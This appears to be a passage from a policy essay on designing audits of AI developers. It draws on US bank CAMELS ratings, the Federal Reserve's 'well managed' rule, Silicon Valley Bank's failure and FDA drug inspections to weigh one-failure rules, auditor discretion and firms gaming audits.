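If a firm has six independent subsystems and each is sound 95% of the time, all six are sound only 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Under the one-failure rule, an inspector who examined all six would fail more than a quarter of such firms, while one who examined only two would fail about 10%. A firm's verdict therefore depends partly on how much the inspector examined, and readers comparing two companies' audit results need to know how much each audit covered.

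The rule is less harsh if faults cluster. In the earlier example with one badly managed firm in ten, the average subsystem is still sound 95% of the time, but 81% of firms have no failed subsystem. The table compares three rules for that example, assuming the auditor examines all six subsystems and makes no mistakes.

| A firm fails if | Badly managed firms that fail | Other firms that fail |
|---|---|---|
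| Any one subsystem fails | 90% | 11% |
| Any two subsystems fail | 62% | 0.6% |
| The overseeing subsystem fails, or any two fail | 67% | 2.4% |

Under the one-failure rule, slightly more than half of the condemned firms are not badly managed, because only one firm in ten is badly managed. An auditor who wants to identify bad management should probably wait for a second failure. But an auditor who wants to prevent harm may not want to wait, because one contaminated production line can hurt patients even at a well-managed firm.

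The third rule looks only a little better than the second at catching badly managed firms, but the example leaves out the third rule's main advantage. An overseer's failure makes the records on the other five subsystems less reliable, so an auditor might miss the second failure that the second rule requires.

### How US bank examiners combine their findings

US bank examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also give the bank a composite rating on the same scale, known as CAMELS after the components. Under the current rules, management gets "special consideration" in the composite, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), but examiners decide exactly how much weight to give it. Management's role is a little like that of the quality unit in a drug inspection,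 except that a poor management rating doesn't automatically lead to a poor composite rating.

Some evidence suggests that the ratings work. The notice cites research by Correia and colleagues (2025), who found that the ratings were more informative about bank failures than balance sheets alone. The agencies also studied ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that the composite and the components generally moved together, and that management was the most influential component. This is weaker evidence of clustering than it may seem, because examiners base the composite on the components, and an examiner who dislikes a bank's managers may also mark down its liquidity.

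In May 2026, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which sets common standards for these examiners, proposed ending the special consideration given to management. Banks had complained that management counted for too much. The proposal would also generally reserve management ratings of 3 or worse for weaknesses that create "material financial risk", serious breaches of the law, or a few other failings such as unreliable reporting. Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) calls the proposal the first major revision since 1996 and says it affects more than 8,500 institutions.

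Rossi (2026) objects in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* that supervisors would miss clear signs of future trouble. The objection is good because bad management may take years to show up in a bank's earnings. The council asked whether an unsatisfactory management rating should be rare when every other component is satisfactory. If such ratings were rare, the management rating would mostly confirm what the accounts already showed. An AI developer has no accounts that reveal how safe its models are, so its auditors have even more reason to act on early signs of bad oversight.

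FFIEC (2026) announced the final revisions on December 4 without mentioning management's special weight. The agencies still have to adopt them. Until then, examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, will use the old system, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

The Federal Reserve tried a rule much closer to the FDA's. From 2018 it rated the largest bank holding companies on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A company with a deficient rating in any of the three could not count as "well managed", which limited its freedom to expand. Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) report that a former Fed vice chair called this the "ascetic principle", and that the Fed voted six to one in November 2025 to abandon it.

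Companies now keep their "well managed" status with one rating of Deficient-1, the milder of two grades of deficiency. They lose it with two such ratings or a single Deficient-2. In *Revisions to the Large Financial Institution Rating System*, the Federal Reserve argues from its experience since 2018 that a company with one Deficient-1 rating is generally strong enough to operate safely, even under stress. Some commenters replied that certain banks that later failed would have counted as well managed under the new rule.

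*Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed deemed roughly 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets well managed by June 2026, a sharp rise from 2024. The Fed hadn't changed the criteria for the component ratings, so part of the rise probably came from the new rule rather than better management.

Auditors of AI developers could borrow the two grades of deficiency. A mild failure in training data might then count against a company only if there were another failure too, while one severe failure would still be enough.

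### Silicon Valley Bank

California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on March 10, 2023, the second-biggest bank failure in US history, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse*. The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision of the bank and concluded that the bank's board and managers had failed to manage their risks. It also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to make sure the bank fixed the weaknesses they did identify.

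The third finding is the most relevant to AI audits. The supervisors had found real faults, and the rating system already gave special weight to management. But a rating can't protect anyone if supervisors keep recording problems without forcing a decision. Each new finding may seem like a reason to investigate further before acting.

It is hard to say whether a stricter rule would have saved the bank. The Fed staff who wrote the review had not supervised the bank directly and had less than seven weeks to complete it. In the preface, the Federal Reserve acknowledges that the staff had the benefit of hindsight and that longer study might lead to different conclusions. Michael Barr, the Fed official who led the review, later cast the only vote against ending the one-failure rule. FindKnowDo's *Fed Finalizes Revisions to Rating System for Large Financial Institutions* quotes his warning that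 the change would "weaken large bank oversight".

The FDA sets deadlines for classifying a failed inspection and acting on it, which makes indefinite delay less likely. An AI auditor could similarly set a repair date for each serious fault, so that a developer could not keep describing overdue repairs as work in progress. A fault still open after its repair date would count as a failure of its subsystem unless the auditor gave written reasons for an extension.

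### Too severe to use

An inspector who can only condemn a whole firm or let it off may let too many off. *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages* argues that the FDA hesitates to issue Official Action Indicated (OAI) classifications and does so very rarely. Fear of causing shortages could be one reason. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that shortages tended to follow soon after plants received this classification.

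The study, by researchers including Iris Wang and Gopesh Anand, concluded the opposite, that OAI classifications reduced the risk of later shortages and that harsher outcomes helped more than milder ones. A plant in bad condition is more likely both to fail its inspection and to run short of drugs, so a simple comparison can't show that the inspection caused the shortage. The researchers instead based their conclusion on instrumental variables, a method that isolates differences in classification unrelated to the plant's own condition.

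Gies Business' *Study* (2025), from the researchers' university, presents this as a refutation of the GAO. That may be too strong, because the method depends on assumptions that data can't fully confirm. The result is also an average, so it is little reassurance to a regulator dealing with a dominant supplier, as Intas was for cisplatin.

A better reply is that the verdict doesn't have to determine the penalty. FDA's *Overview of Drug Manufacturing Inspections* (2023) explains that most of the agency's compliance actions involve no evidence of failing drugs on the market. Factories have several layers of control, and the FDA usually wants a firm to repair a broken layer before the others fail too. An auditor could similarly find an AI developer out of control and recommend that it delay its next model while customers keep using the current one. But someone has to set the consequences in advance,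 because otherwise the developer can easily escape any penalty.

### Polishing the overseer

If auditors always examine the same subsystem, a company has good reason to make that one look better than the rest. Bank ratings can create a similar incentive, and the FFIEC warns in a Federal Register notice that managers may neglect risk management practices that don't affect their bank's rating.

By Bayes' rule, an audit would tell the inspector less if failing quality units could be made to look sound. In the first example, a failing quality unit raised the chance of bad production to 44%. If half of all failing units now look sound, catching one still raises the chance to 44%. But when a unit looks sound, the chance of bad production is 7.1% instead of 3.6%, so a pass provides less reassurance. The loss is greater if only firms with bad production disguise their failing units. If half of those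 firms succeed, catching a failing unit raises the chance to just 28%.

A developer that prepares its safety team for an audit may also fix other subsystems, because the team can't get better at investigating incidents without finding out what went wrong in training or deployment. But forging records is easier, which is another reason for auditors not to announce which other subsystems they will inspect, and to check some of the safety team's records directly.

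### How much the auditor decides

An audit by subsystems depends on words such as "pattern" and "adequate", which two auditors may interpret differently. Bank supervisors have the same problem. Campbell (2026) reports in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* that the proposed changes to CAMELS were meant to make ratings clearer, but that banks, credit unions and supervisors all complained that "material financial risk" was ambiguous.

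The one-failure rule makes an auditor's mistakes more serious. If a company's six subsystems are all sound, but the auditor has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each one, the company has a 26% chance of failing the audit.

A checklist would not remove this discretion, because someone still has to decide whether an incident review was good enough to earn a "Yes", and the tally doesn't show how they decided. It is better to make auditors explain their judgements. The FFIEC's proposal does this by requiring examiners to document why they considered any factor that isn't on the standard list. A developer could then challenge a specific reason instead of arguing about a score.

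A second auditor would also help. If a subsystem failed only when two independent auditors agreed, each with the same 5% error rate, the sound company's risk of failing would drop from 26% to about 1.5%. But the auditors would also miss more real failures. If each would catch 90% of them alone, they would both catch only 81%.

FDA headquarters acts as a second reviewer for drug inspections, but it relies largely on evidence the first investigator collected, so one bad interview or misread record could mislead both. A second auditor at an AI developer should rerun a test or interview staff again before confirming that a subsystem has failed.
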